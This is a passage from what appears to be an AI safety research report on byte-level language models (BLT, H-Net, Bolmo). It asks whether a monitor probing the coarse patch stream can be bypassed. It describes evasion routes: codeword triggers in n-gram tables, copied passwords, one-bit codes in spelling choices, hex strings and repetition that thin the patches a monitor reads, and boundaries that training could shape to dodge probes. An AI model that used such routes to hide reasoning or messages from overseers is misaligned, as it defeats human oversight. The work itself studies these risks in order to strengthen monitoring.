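| MegaByte, basic | None | All earlier patches |
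| MegaByte with cross-patch attention (18 local layers, 8-byte patches) | 144 bytes | Anything further back |
| BLT 8B | 3,584 bytes, or about 512 if the decoder's window stops at patch boundaries | Anything further back, unless written text relays it |
| SpaceByte as trained by Hwang and colleagues | 16,384 bytes | None within the training length of 8,192 bytes |
| H-Net | No fixed limit | None with certainty |

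For BLT 8B, the answer depends on the length of the text. The local modules can reach back 3,584 bytes, so at the end of a 16,000-byte context, roughly the oldest 12,400 bytes can influence the next prediction only through the global model. But 3,584 bytes hold roughly 600 English words, at about six bytes per word including the space. Many prompts are shorter than that, and the local modules can reach everything in them.

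## How much can the small byte-level modules compute on their own?

A local module that can access a whole prompt may still be too small to do much with it. If planning and deception need the large network, it matters less that some information can bypass the coarse stream. How small the local modules are depends on whether one counts parameters, computation, stored memory or layers.

### Shares of parameters and computation

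The compute formula of Yu and colleagues, which puts the local share of BLT 8B's computation at about 9%, also works for other models. With L parameters in the local layers, G in the global layers and an average patch length of P, the local share is

L / (L + G/P).

According to Hwang and colleagues, an H-Net layer of width D has about 6D² parameters if it is a Mamba-2 layer and 12D² if it is a Transformer layer. The Large model's eight outer layers have a width of 1,024, so L is 8 × 6 × 1,024², or about 50 million. Its 22 global layers have a width of 1,536, so G is 22 × 12 × 1,536², or about 623 million. Dividing G by 4.8 bytes per patch gives 130 million multiplications per byte, so the local share is 50/(50 + 130), or 28%.

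| Model | Parameters in local layers | Parameters in global layers | Local share of parameters | Local share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT 400M | 57M | 470M | 11% | 35% |
| BLT 1B | 125M | 1.26B | 9% | 31% |
| BLT 2B | 125M | 2B | 6% | 22% |
| BLT 4B | 125M | 4.1B | 3% | 12% |
| BLT 8B | 140M | 6.4B | 2% | 9% |
| H-Net Large, one level | 50M | 623M | 7% | 28% |
| H-Net XL, one level | 50M | 1.2B | 4% | 16% |
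| LOCAL64 | 24M | 327M | 7% | 20–23% |

The BLT rows all assume patches of 4.5 bytes. The published parameter count for the global model of BLT 1B is a rounded "1B", so the table uses a count calculated from its 25 layers of width 2,048. LOCAL64 is the model with four-byte patches from *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*. Its entry is a range because the value depends on whether the small patch encoder runs once per patch or once per byte.

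These shares count only the multiplications by the layers' weights. Pagnoni and colleagues publish formulas that also cover attention between positions and cross-attention between bytes and patches. With a context of 16,000 bytes and cross-attention assigned to the local side, they give BLT 8B a local share of about 11%. The H-Net estimate is less certain because it comes to 0.36 billion operations per byte, counting multiplications and additions separately, while Hwang and colleagues report 0.43 billion. The local share is 23% if the missing operations all belong to the global model and 40% if they all belong to the outer modules.

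The local modules' share falls with scale because developers enlarge them much less than the global model. H-Net Large and H-Net XL have outer modules of the same size. Between BLT 400M and BLT 8B, the global model grows nearly fourteenfold and the local layers about two and a half times. Developers could instead enlarge the byte-level layers in proportion to the rest of the model, as SpaceByte does and Bolmo does not.

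The local modules' share of the computation rises again with longer patches. In their experiments with eight-byte patches, Pagnoni and colleagues used three encoder layers instead of one. An 8B model with that layout would do about 18% of its computation in the local modules. A second level of hierarchy also increases the share of computation that happens outside the innermost stream, where a monitor on that stream would miss it. If the first level's patches average three bytes, the two-level H-Net Large does about 28% of its computation at the byte level and another 14% in the middle level.

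A local module isn't necessarily a problem for a monitor just because it does a large share of the computation. In the MegaByte text model without cross-patch attention (350 million local parameters, 921 million global parameters and eight-byte patches), the local model does about 75% of the computation, but it gets information about earlier patches only from the global model. In contrast, BLT 8B's local modules do little computation but can reach back thousands of bytes.

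### A memory that takes almost no computation

None of these counts include BLT's lookup tables for short byte sequences. At every byte, the encoder takes the strings formed by the last three bytes, the last four, and so on up to eight. Such strings are called n-grams. After the "t" in "The cat", it has "cat", " cat", "e cat", "he cat" and "The cat", and it skips the eight-byte string because the text is still too short. A hash function converts each string into a row number by treating the bytes as digits of a very large number and taking the remainder after division by the table size. The encoder adds the rows it finds to the vector for the current byte and divides by seven:

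eᵢ = (xᵢ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ + E₆ + E₇ + E₈) / 7.

Each n-gram length has its own table of 500,000 rows. At a width of 1,280, the six tables hold

6 × 500,000 × 1,280 = 3.84 billion numbers,

about 27 times as many as the local layers. With the tables included, the local side of BLT 8B holds 38% of the model's stored numbers. But each byte uses at most six of the three million rows, and adding them takes fewer than 8,000 additions. Pagnoni and colleagues count the lookup as zero operations.

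A lookup can return anything that depends only on the exact last few bytes, such as the likely ending of a word or the fact that a string belongs to a well-known name. It could also return a distinctive vector for an eight-letter codeword before any layer has run. Because of the skip path, the decoder could in principle respond to the codeword without using the global model, though a probe on the coarse stream might also detect the codeword.

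A lookup cannot relate two strings that are more than eight bytes apart. It also does not generalize, because changing one letter leads to different rows, which training has to fill separately. For example, "123+456=" has eight bytes, so a row could store the first digit of the answer. But there are a million sums of this form and only 500,000 rows, and the table would not contain the answer to a sum that was missing from the training data, so adding the numbers takes computation in the layers.

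Different strings can also land in the same row and so share its stored values. There are 16.8 million possible three-byte strings, about 34 for each row, though most never occur in ordinary text. *TF-Engram* (2026), which studies similar tables in token models, argues that such collisions make the stored values less precise, and that this is a particular problem for names, technical terms and other fixed phrases, which the tables suit best. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reduces the problem by using several hash functions for each n-gram length, whereas BLT uses one.

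In BLT, collisions seem to increase the loss little on average. Pagnoni and colleagues replaced half of the hashed rows with exact entries for the most frequent strings, which cannot collide. At the same total table size, the loss on text like the training data was 0.830 bits per byte with or without this change. However, a codeword would be a rare string, and rare strings barely affect the average.

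### How the tables change the work of the layers

To find out how to divide ten local layers between the encoder and decoder, Pagnoni and colleagues trained versions of BLT with and without the tables. They measured the losses on text similar to the training data.

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Loss without tables | Loss with tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.850 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 7 | not reported | 0.824 |
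| 5 | 5 | 0.843 | 0.844 |

With one encoder layer, the tables lowered the loss by 0.028 bits per byte, or about 0.13 bits for a patch of 4.5 bytes, but with five layers they made no difference. A deeper encoder probably learns to recognize short strings by itself. With the tables, it doesn't need to, so those layers can be used in the decoder instead. The sharp change between five and three encoder layers is harder to explain, but chance differences between training runs may account for part of it, since there is only one figure for each layout.

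*Lngram* (2026) reports a related effect in models that are not hierarchical. Replacing some local pattern matching with table lookups increased the models' effective depth, meaning that more of their layers did useful work. Lngram also computes its lookup keys from the model's internal vectors instead of the raw text, so it can match patterns that differ in spelling. If a developer added such tables to a local decoder, the decoder could recognize more than fixed strings with little extra computation.

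BLT's tables helped more on Wikipedia than on web pages or code. In a model with one billion parameters, the largest tables tested reduced the loss on Wikipedia from 0.892 to 0.831 bits per byte, on web pages from 0.867 to 0.846 and on code from 0.506 to 0.478. The larger gain on Wikipedia fits the idea that the tables store names and set phrases, which are common there. Tables for shorter strings helped more than tables for longer ones. With 100,000 rows each, tables for strings of three to five bytes reduced the loss on text like the training data from 0.850 to 0.837, and tables for six to eight bytes reduced it to 0.842.

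Counting layers or multiplications therefore underestimates what BLT's local modules can do with familiar strings. H-Net has no such tables, so its outer modules have to store any information about words in their 50 million parameters.

### Small byte models as a ceiling

Small models that run every layer on every byte give a rough limit on what local computation achieves without a global model. To compare with H-Net, Hwang and colleagues trained several of these models on the same data with about the same compute per byte. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage, so guessing scores 25%. The last column averages seven such tests of language understanding and everyday knowledge.

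| Model | Layers | Parameters | Bits per byte | HellaSwag | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaByte | 28 Mamba-2 | 190M | 0.845 | 42.0% | 44.3% |
| LlamaByte, windowed attention | 16 Transformer | 210M | 0.859 | 40.5% | 44.1% |
| H-Net Large, one level | 8 Mamba-2 and 22 Transformer | 680M | 0.755 | 55.5% | 53.6% |

MambaByte is the most useful comparison because it uses the same type of layer as H-Net's outer modules, at the same width. It has 28 of these layers, and H-Net's outer modules have eight. A stack of 28 can do whatever a stack of eight can, since the other 20 could leave the vectors unchanged. If training finds good solutions in both cases, H-Net's outer modules on their own should do no better than MambaByte's 0.845 bits per byte and 42.0%.

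This is a loose upper bound. MambaByte has three and a half times as many layers as H-Net's outer modules, and it was trained to predict text on its own. The outer modules were trained to work with a global model and may do very badly without its output. Running a trained H-Net with that output removed would test this more directly.

The bound also applies only to average performance. The outer modules could be as good as a much larger network at one narrow skill, such as reproducing a memorized string, and the averages would not show it. The bound does not carry over to BLT either, which has n-gram tables and different training data.

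Even so, the upper limit on what these modules can compute alone is high enough to matter. MambaByte's loss is only 12% above H-Net's, and its margin over guessing on HellaSwag is more than half of H-Net's. Wang and colleagues found that a 50-million-parameter byte model, about the size of H-Net's outer modules, usually agrees with a much larger one. A small byte-level network can write plausible text for most of a sentence. But on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, MambaByte scored 51.7% and H-Net scored 58.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

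Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary byte Transformers form something like a hierarchy without having one built in. Certain positions collect information about the surrounding text, much as a patch vector does. If a local decoder did the same, its fine-level states could hold summaries of earlier text that a probe on the coarse stream would miss. The Transformers in the study were much deeper than any local module, so it is unclear whether a few layers are enough.

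### Rearranging letters

BLT 8B spells almost perfectly but does much worse on some other byte-level tasks. On CUTE, the benchmark of simple text manipulations that includes the spelling test, it was correct 48.7% of the time when replacing one letter with another, 35.9% when deleting a letter and 11.5% when swapping two letters. Spelling a word is mostly copying its letters in order, while swapping requires finding two positions, remembering both letters and writing each in the other's place.

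In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser investigated which parts of a model this computation depends on. They trained English models from scratch and varied which layers ran on every byte and which ran once per word. They also ran attention and feedforward networks at different levels within the same layer. The smaller models had 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, and the larger ones had 24 layers and about 400 million.

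After general training, each model received further training in one of two ways. The first used only examples of the CUTE tasks, 500 per task, to show how well the architecture could do on them with dedicated training. The second mixed the same kind of examples into ordinary text, at 1% of the data.

| Layers in order | CUTE, trained on the tasks only | CUTE, tasks mixed into ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
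| *12 layers* | | |
| All byte-level | 94.0% | 31.2% |
| 3 byte, 6 word, 3 byte | 37.8% | 15.1% |
| 1 byte, 10 word, 1 byte | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| The same, but with byte-level attention in the middle | 64.0% | 23.9% |
| The same, but with byte-level feedforward networks in the middle | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| *24 layers* | | |
| All byte-level | 97.5% | 55.8% |
| 3 byte, 18 word, 3 byte | 91.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 byte, 18 word, 5 byte | 92.0% | 17.8% |

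The 12-layer model with only two byte-level layers failed completely at CUTE. Giving its middle layers byte-level attention raised the score to 64.0%, even though their feedforward networks still ran once per word. Byte-level feedforward networks without byte-level attention barely helped. Rearranging letters mainly requires moving information between individual byte positions, and the model needs more than two layers to do that. The loss was specific to this kind of task. On three general benchmarks, the model with two byte-level layers averaged 39.8%, compared with 41.2% for the fully byte-level model.

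The 24-layer results suggest that a few byte-level layers can be enough. The last layout in the table, which Edman and Fraser consider closest to BLT and Bolmo, has six byte-level layers. After training on the tasks alone, it scored 92.0% overall and 84.4% on swapping letters. A 12-layer model with the same number of byte-level layers, three at each end, scored only 37.8%. The larger models were wider and were trained on four times as much text, so the number of byte-level layers was not the only limit. BLT may therefore score poorly on swapping letters because predicting ordinary text rarely requires that skill.

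In these models, the word-level layers directly update the vectors at word boundaries rather than a separate sequence of patch vectors. They also took part in every task, for example by helping to interpret the instruction. The experiment therefore shows that rearranging letters requires byte-level attention, but not that the byte-level layers could do the whole task alone.

The mixed training is more relevant to monitoring because it is closer to what a developer would normally do, and the BLT-like layout did poorly under it. But a developer who wanted better spelling could add task data or more byte-level attention, and either change would strengthen the part of the model that a probe on the coarse stream doesn't read.

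### What a few layers can and cannot do

The best reason to expect planning to happen in the global model is depth. An attention layer lets each position collect information from other positions once. If each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous one, the model needs several layers to work through the steps before it writes anything. A path through BLT 8B's local modules alone has seven layers, and a path that includes the global model has 39. For H-Net Large, the figures are eight and 30.

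A Mamba-2 layer updates its running state at every byte, but this does not remove the limit. How it updates the state depends on the incoming vector, not on what the state already holds. The layer can therefore accumulate information over a long text, but it can't use one conclusion in its state to work out the next, which has to happen in a later layer.

A local decoder could get around the limit by writing intermediate results into the text, since every new byte starts another pass through the layers. Those results would be in the output, where a person or a text monitor could look for them.

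Bolmo's training also favours leaving the reasoning to the global model. In the first stage, Minixhofer and colleagues froze the global model and trained only the new modules around it. The encoder learned to produce the same vectors as the original model's token table, and the decoder learned to give text the same probabilities as the original model. The original model did these jobs with a table lookup and one matrix multiplication. The new modules therefore start with work that requires spelling and word division but little reasoning, though later training could give them more reasoning to do.

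Copying needs much less depth. For example, if a password appeared earlier in the text and the model has just written its first four characters again, two attention layers can find the next character. The first adds information about the preceding bytes to each byte's vector. The second finds where the same four characters occurred earlier and retrieves the character that followed. In BLT, the n-gram tables may already do the first step, because each byte's vector can identify the string that ends there. Seven layers are more than enough if the password is within the decoder's reach.

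Short codes may also need little depth. A model could hide one bit in each choice between "color" and "colour", or between one space and two after a full stop. Working out a message worth hiding probably requires the global model, but applying a fixed rule such as "use the British spelling for a one" does not. If the message is already in the prompt, the local modules might be able to encode it using nothing from the global model beyond its ordinary predictions.

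The small size of the local modules therefore somewhat limits a model's ability to plan an elaborate deception outside the coarse stream, at least if it does not write its intermediate steps into the text. It does little to prevent a memorized response to a codeword, a copied secret or a simple code. Such skills can fit into a network the size of the 12-layer byte model that scored 94.0% on CUTE, and BLT 8B's local layers have more parameters than that model.

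## Who decides what enters the coarse stream?

BLT and H-Net run a large global model once per patch, so the rule that places patch boundaries determines how often that model runs and how many vectors a monitor on the coarse stream receives. The rule assigns each byte a 1 if a new patch starts there and a 0 if not. During generation, it can't depend on text that hasn't been written yet. Published designs differ in how much training, or the text itself, can influence where the boundaries fall.

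| Rule | Example | What determines a boundary | Can training for prediction move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stride | MegaByte | Position in the text | No |
| Spaces | SpaceByte | The preceding byte | No |
| Entropy threshold | BLT | The uncertainty of a separate small model | No |
| Supervised predictor | Bolmo | Encoder states in a prompt, decoder output in new text | Partly |
| Learned routing | H-Net | Encoder states | Yes |

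### Fixed strides and spaces

A fixed stride gives the model no control over where the text is cut. With four-byte patches, "The cat sat." becomes "The ", "cat " and "sat.". Adding "So " to the start changes the patches to "So T", "he c", "at s" and "at.". The writer of a text can shift the cuts but can't make them less frequent, so a monitor gets one vector for every four bytes whatever the text contains.

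SpaceByte starts a new patch after each space-like byte. Pagnoni and colleagues define a space-like byte as any byte that is not a Latin letter, a digit or a continuation byte (any byte after the first in a multi-byte character). The cat sentence again gives three patches, and putting "So " in front adds a fourth without changing the other three. English text averages about six bytes per patch under this rule.

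Training cannot change the rule, but the text still affects how often it triggers the global model. A string of 400 hexadecimal digits contains no space-like byte, so the global model would not run again until the string ended. With fixed patches of eight bytes, it would run 50 times. A model could write an encoded message as such a string, and the monitor would receive few vectors from a passage it should check.

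### BLT's entropy threshold

BLT gets its boundaries from a second language model, with 100 million parameters and 14 layers, trained on the same data to predict the next byte. At each position, BLT calculates the entropy of this model's prediction:

H(xₜ) = −Σ p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) log p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the 256 byte values v.

If the model gives "c" a probability of one half and "s" and "d" a quarter each, the entropy is 1.5 bits. Pagnoni and colleagues tested two ways to turn entropies into boundaries. One starts a patch where the entropy is high, and the other where it has risen sharply since the previous byte:

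H(xₜ) > θ_g, or H(xₜ) − H(xₜ₋₁) > θ_r.

Suppose the entropies for the cat sentence, in bits, are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| T | h | e | space | c | a | t | space | s | a | t | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

With a threshold of 2 bits, the first rule produces five patches: "The ", "c", "at ", "sat" and ".". With a threshold of 1.5 bits, the second rule finds sharp rises only at "c" and "s", so the patches are "The ", "cat " and "sat.". In "George R.R. Martin", a real example from Pagnoni and colleagues, the first rule also puts the first letter, "G", in its own patch, and the next patch runs from the "e" to the end of the name.

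A byte's entropy depends only on the text before it. BLT can therefore place the boundary before it writes an uncertain byte, so the global model runs in time to help predict that byte.

The developers choose the threshold that gives the average patch length they want on the training data. They compute the boundaries while loading the data, so training BLT itself does not change the boundaries. Pagnoni and colleagues note that an entropy model with a short enough context can become a lookup table. With two bytes of context, the table would need 65,536 entries, and a developer could inspect every one.

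The text still influences the boundaries, whether a user or BLT wrote it. In a random string of hexadecimal digits, the entropy stays near 4 bits. A rule based on high entropy would place a boundary before almost every digit. The rule based on rises would place one at the start and then only where the estimates rose by more than the threshold. This follows from the formulas, and the practical effect would depend on how steady the small model's estimates are.

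### Long patches in repeated text

Pagnoni and colleagues found that entropy patching produces progressively longer patches in repetitive text such as multiple-choice questions. In one question from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the phrase "10 times, with an rms deviation of about" appears four times. The first copy is split into many short patches, but the next three fall into very long ones because the small model has the earlier copies in its context and can predict the phrase easily. The global model then runs much less often than a comparable token model would. Pagnoni and colleagues call this effect entropy drift and note that it saves compute but may be undesirable for reasoning.

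The large training run with patches of 4.5 bytes cleared the entropy model's context at every new line and used the rule based on rises in entropy, which suffers less from drift. Clearing the context should stop copies of a phrase on earlier lines from making it predictable. It does not help with repetition within a line, and the writer of the text controls where the lines break. The paper does not report how much drift remained.

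Drift would give a monitor that reads once per patch fewer vectors to read. A 900-byte passage normally produces about 200. If repetition stretched the patches to an average of 45 bytes, it would produce 20. If the monitor averaged a probe's scores over all patches, the passage would also have a tenth of its usual weight in the average. Weighting each score by the length of its patch would correct the average.

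The gaps often do little harm, because the monitor could read the same words when they first appeared. If one word in a repeated passage changes, the small model will probably become uncertain again soon afterwards and trigger a new boundary. But writing a predictable passage can be an important action, such as repeating a password from the prompt. The characters after the first few are easy to predict, so they may all fall into one patch, and the monitor would get no new vector while the model wrote them.

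The operator can reduce the gaps by lowering the threshold. When Pagnoni and colleagues lowered it from 0.6 to 0.1 for their benchmark tests, BLT did better.

### H-Net's learned routing

H-Net has no separate model for boundaries. Two learned matrices, W_q and W_k, turn the encoder's states into a query for each byte and a key for the byte before it:

qₜ = W_q x̂ₜ, kₜ₋₁ = W_k x̂ₜ₋₁.

The boundary predictor then compares their directions:

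pₜ = ½ (1 − qₜ·kₜ₋₁ / (‖qₜ‖ ‖kₜ₋₁‖)).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A new patch starts where pₜ is at least 0.5, which means the angle is at least 90 degrees. The first byte of a text always starts a patch. Hwang and colleagues chose this score because they expected neighbouring states to be less similar where the context or meaning changes.

Here is an example with made-up vectors of two entries each. At the "c" in "The cat sat.", the key from the preceding space is (1, 0) and the query from "c" is (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is −0.6, so p is 0.8 and a patch starts. At the next byte, the key from "c" is (1, 0) and the query from "a" is (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.8, so p is 0.1 and the "a" joins the patch.

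Training adjusts a network by calculating how a small change in each number would affect the loss. This does not work for a yes-or-no decision, because changing the boundary probability p from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't move the boundaries. H-Net therefore blends each global output with the ones before it, a step called smoothing. The boundary probability sets the proportions of the blend, so the loss changes gradually with p and training can adjust it.

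Smoothing uses the probabilities only at bytes where a patch started. To train the probabilities at other bytes too, H-Net multiplies the vector copied to each byte by the predictor's confidence in its decision there, which is p at a boundary and 1 − p elsewhere. In the forward computation H-Net rounds this factor up to 1, so it doesn't affect the output, but training uses the unrounded value. With this technique, called a straight-through estimator, training favors confident decisions that help prediction. When Hwang and colleagues removed smoothing, prediction became much worse and the average patch length fluctuated severely during training. Removing the estimator or the cosine comparison did less damage.

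H-Net's training therefore moves boundaries to wherever they reduce the loss. A boundary can also depend on text from far back, because the encoder carries a running state. Training the model to avoid a probe's alarms might teach it to start its patches at bytes whose states don't trigger the probe, without any change in behaviour. There seems to be no published test of this.

### What the ratio loss controls

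If training rewarded only good predictions, H-Net might start a patch at almost every byte, which would save no compute. It could also compress so heavily that it lost important information. Hwang and colleagues add a second term to the training loss:

L_ratio = N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)].

Here N is the target patch length, F is the share of bytes that start a patch, and G is the average of pₜ. F changes only in steps, so training adjusts it through G. When F and G are equal, the loss is smallest if both are 1/N. With a target of six bytes, the loss is then 1 if one byte in six starts a patch, 1.8 if every second byte does, and 6 if every byte does.

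The target is a weak constraint. H-Net Large's patches averaged 4.8 bytes instead of the target of six. If F equals G, the ratio loss at that length is 1.0125, compared with 1 at the target. Its weight in training is 0.03, so missing the target adds less than 0.0004 to the total loss. The prediction loss is 0.755 bits per byte, or about 0.52 in the natural-log units that training normally uses, so a tiny improvement in prediction is enough to offset the penalty for the extra patches. The two-level models had an overall target of nine bytes, but the XL versions averaged 6.9 on English, 7.2 on code and 5.8 on Chinese.

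The formula contains only averages, so it does not determine which bytes start the patches. If p is 1 at three bytes of "The cat sat." and 0 at the other nine, the ratio loss is the same whether the three are "T", "c" and "s" or "T", "h" and "e". The patches can also be dense in one passage and sparse in another. A 300-byte stretch would normally contain about 62 boundaries. If it had none, the average patch length in an 8,192-byte training sequence would rise from 4.8 to about 5.0, which is closer to the target. The ratio loss also applies only during training, so it does not enforce an average when someone uses the model.

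Because H-Net keeps only the encoder state at the first byte of each patch, the boundaries also determine which states enter the coarse stream. Later patch vectors can still contain content from the dropped states, but only to the extent that training has made that content useful. Hwang and colleagues mention averaging the states of a patch instead, which would give each state some influence on the patch vector. They preferred selecting one state because it was simple and worked well.

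### Bolmo's boundaries and the next byte

Bolmo scores boundaries with the same cosine formula but compares each byte with the one after it. Minixhofer and colleagues added this look-ahead to make Bolmo's patches match the original model's tokens, since tokenizers also use later text. In their example, a tokenizer ends a token after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". The two texts are identical up to and including the "r", so a predictor that has only that text must make the same decision in both cases.

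Bolmo's boundary predictor was trained to copy the tokenizer's boundaries, and it quickly reached an accuracy above 99%. It can look ahead in a prompt because the next byte already exists. For new text, Bolmo's decoder predicts the boundary together with the byte. Its output vocabulary contains every byte value twice, once plain and once with a mark for the end of a patch. While Bolmo is writing, its own output therefore determines when the global model runs next. This control is very direct, but an operator can record each mark because it is part of a discrete output symbol.

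A model trained to copy an external boundary rule can also depart from it. In experiments with a smaller version, Minixhofer and colleagues trained the boundary predictor on longer patches made by merging the original tokens. The trained model did not reach the target patch length, because it learned to sacrifice boundary accuracy for better next-byte predictions. No gradients passed through the boundary decisions, so next-byte prediction probably influenced them through the encoder that both tasks share.

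Minixhofer and colleagues chose not to train these look-ahead boundaries end to end, as H-Net does with its own. A yes-or-no boundary can carry at most one bit of information about the next byte. With H-Net's method, the exact boundary score would also affect the decoder. In a 16-bit number format, that score could carry up to 16 bits, and eight are enough to identify a byte. The model could learn to encode the next byte in the score, and the decoder could then read that byte instead of predicting it. The researchers give this as a reason for their design but do not report a model that did it. H-Net avoids the problem because its score depends only on the current and previous bytes.

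The same reasoning matters for monitoring because a number meant to describe only how the text is segmented could also carry other information. If that information improves predictions, training can push the model to include it. H-Net's scores cannot contain future text, but they could carry information about earlier text to the decoder.

### Boundaries as a signal

The positions of the boundaries can carry information even if the decoder never receives the scores. If a share q of all bytes starts a patch, the pattern of ones and zeros can hold at most

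−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per byte. With patches of 4.8 bytes, q is 0.208 and the limit is 0.74 bits per byte, or 3.5 bits per patch. That is tiny next to a patch vector's nominal capacity of thousands of bits, but it adds up to about 6,000 bits over 8,192 bytes. The real figure must be much lower if most boundaries simply follow the words.

But a few bits can be enough for a warning sign. Suppose an encoder learned to start an extra patch in the middle of a word whenever it detected a trigger phrase. The extra patch would give the global model another step and change which output the decoder receives. A probe that treated every patch vector alike might miss this, but a monitor that also recorded the patch boundaries could detect the unusual one. Recording boundaries takes little compute or storage, because the model has already computed them and they need only one bit per byte.

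### Can boundaries and language modelling be separated?

A monitor would be easier to maintain if developers could improve a model without moving its boundaries. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, August 2026) proposes that they can. It is a position paper with some preliminary measurements, and its two main experiments have been planned but not run.

Haltiuk starts from Bolmo's doubled vocabulary, in which each entry combines a byte b with a mark m for whether the patch ends. At each step the model gives every entry a probability p(b, m). Summing over the marks gives a distribution over bytes, and summing over the bytes gives the probability of a boundary. One planned experiment would train a Bolmo model to imitate another model's byte distribution, then check whether it gained the other model's skill and kept its own boundaries. The other would change the boundaries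 and try to preserve the byte predictions. Haltiuk expects this to be harder than it sounds, because new boundaries change the vectors that the global model receives.

Haltiuk measures the divergence between two sets of boundaries as 1 minus their F₁ score, a standard measure of agreement, with each byte counted as either a boundary or not. If two models each place two boundaries in a sentence and agree on only one, the divergence is 0.5. On this measure, Bolmo's boundaries barely differed from those of the tokenizer it had learned to copy. The paper concludes that a model of this kind can learn a given set of boundaries fairly easily, but the result doesn't show that the boundaries would stay the same during later training.

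Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, audited Bwen-8B, a model converted from Qwen3-8B-Base by Bolmo's method. In each of 18 languages, Bwen-8B kept at least 97.07% of the original tokenizer's boundaries.

Kim also shows that a text's encoding limits how accurate a boundary predictor can be. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a vowel sign that belongs to the current written character can have the same first byte in UTF-8 as a letter that starts a new one. With one byte of look-ahead, the predictor has identical information in both cases and has to make the same decision. Kim trained small predictors to find the boundaries between written characters in 17 languages. The average of the rates of missed and false boundaries was 8.76% with UTF-8 and 0.06% with an encoding that puts the more informative byte first.

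If Haltiuk's hypothesis is right, a developer could update a model's knowledge without changing the positions at which a monitor reads the model. A developer could also move those positions without visibly changing the model's abilities, so ordinary benchmarks would not show that the monitor needed retesting.

### How much control a frozen rule removes

Setting the boundaries with a frozen external rule removes most of the control discussed in this section. The rule does not adapt to the model's goals or to a probe, and anyone with the text can recompute the boundaries to check them. The model can influence the boundaries only through what it writes, and with fixed-size patches it cannot change how often they occur.

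On English, placing boundaries at spaces works about as well as learning where to put them. Hwang and colleagues trained versions of H-Net that differed only in how they placed boundaries. At the Large size, the learned boundaries and the space rule both gave a loss of 0.755 bits per byte. At the XL size, the space rule was slightly better, at 0.726 compared with 0.728. On Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, the space rule did worse than a two-level H-Net with learned boundaries, at 0.748 compared with 0.703. The second level may account for part of that difference.

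Pagnoni and colleagues compared patching at spaces with entropy patching in BLT models with eight billion parameters. Entropy patching averaged 64.4% on four benchmarks, and patching at spaces averaged 63.0%. The model that patched at spaces came from an earlier run without cross-attention, so the boundary rule may not explain the whole difference.

Learned boundaries also seem to follow word breaks most of the time. In the passages that Hwang and colleagues display, the one-level H-Net mostly starts patches at spaces and similar characters. In the two-level version, the second level also joins some words that belong together, like "the backbone" and "such as". H-Net often still separates words after the researchers remove the spaces. This suggests that H-Net learns ordinary segmentation even though it is free to place boundaries elsewhere. But these are a few examples of ordinary text, and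 they are weak evidence about a model under pressure to avoid a monitor.

A monitor could use patch density as a signal, raising an alarm when a patch is unusually long or boundaries fall in unusual places. It would need separate baselines for different kinds of text, because repetition and code change the density even when nothing is wrong. Language affects density even more. In the 17 languages that Kim used for the boundary tests, Qwen3's tokenizer produces 6.1 times as many pieces per character as in English. A model that copied those boundaries would run its global model about six times as often per character, and an alarm set for English would be useless for those languages.

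An operator could also force a boundary whenever a patch exceeded a maximum length. BLT scored better on benchmarks with a lower threshold, which suggests that it can work with more boundaries than it had in training. H-Net might handle forced boundaries less well, because its decoder learned to work with boundaries that its encoder placed.

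## Why does a sampled token constrain a model more than a coarse vector does?

A language model generates text one token at a time. It may give "cat" a probability of 73% and "dog" 27%, but only the token that is sampled goes back to the first layer. This step is the sampled-token bottleneck. Patch vectors pass from the encoder into the global model without being sampled.

The bottleneck matters for safety because many models write out their reasoning in sampled tokens before they answer. A monitor can read this text, which is called a chain of thought.

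### Token and vector compared

| | Sampled token | Patch vector in BLT 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal capacity | 17 bits | 65,536 bits |
| Effect of a slight change in the model's state | Usually the same token | A slightly different vector |
| What gives it meaning | Its use in human writing | Its usefulness to later layers |
| What a reader needs | Knowledge of the language | A trained probe or decoder |
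| When the model uses it | Between passes through the network | Within one pass |

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17, bits. A thousand tokens of reasoning can therefore carry at most about 17,000 bits, roughly a quarter of the nominal capacity of a single BLT patch vector.

The model controls only part of those 17 bits, because the program usually picks the token at random from the model's probabilities. If S is the model's internal state and Y is the token, the token reveals

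I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

bits about the state. Suppose the model gives "color" and "colour" equal probability in every state. The choice between them has an entropy of one bit, but that bit comes from the program's random number generator, so I(S; Y) is zero. To send a full bit through the spelling, the model would have to make one spelling almost certain in some states and the other almost certain in the rest.

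Picking a token also erases small differences. If a slight change in the last layer raises the probability of "cat" from 73% to 75% and the program picks "cat" either way, the first layer receives the same input. A similar change in a patch vector would reach the global model.

Sampling also constrains training, because the calculation that adjusts the network cannot continue through the choice of a token, just as it cannot continue through H-Net's yes-or-no boundaries. Sheffield and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning instead searches mainly among texts like those the model already learned to write. Patch vectors are not constrained in this way, so training can adjust every entry to suit the layers that use it, whether or not a person could understand the result.

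The numbers in a patch vector also have no fixed meaning. Suppose one layer produces a vector v and the next multiplies it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix Q, one could replace v with Qv and W with WQ⁻¹, and the result would be the same:

(WQ⁻¹)(Qv) = Wv.

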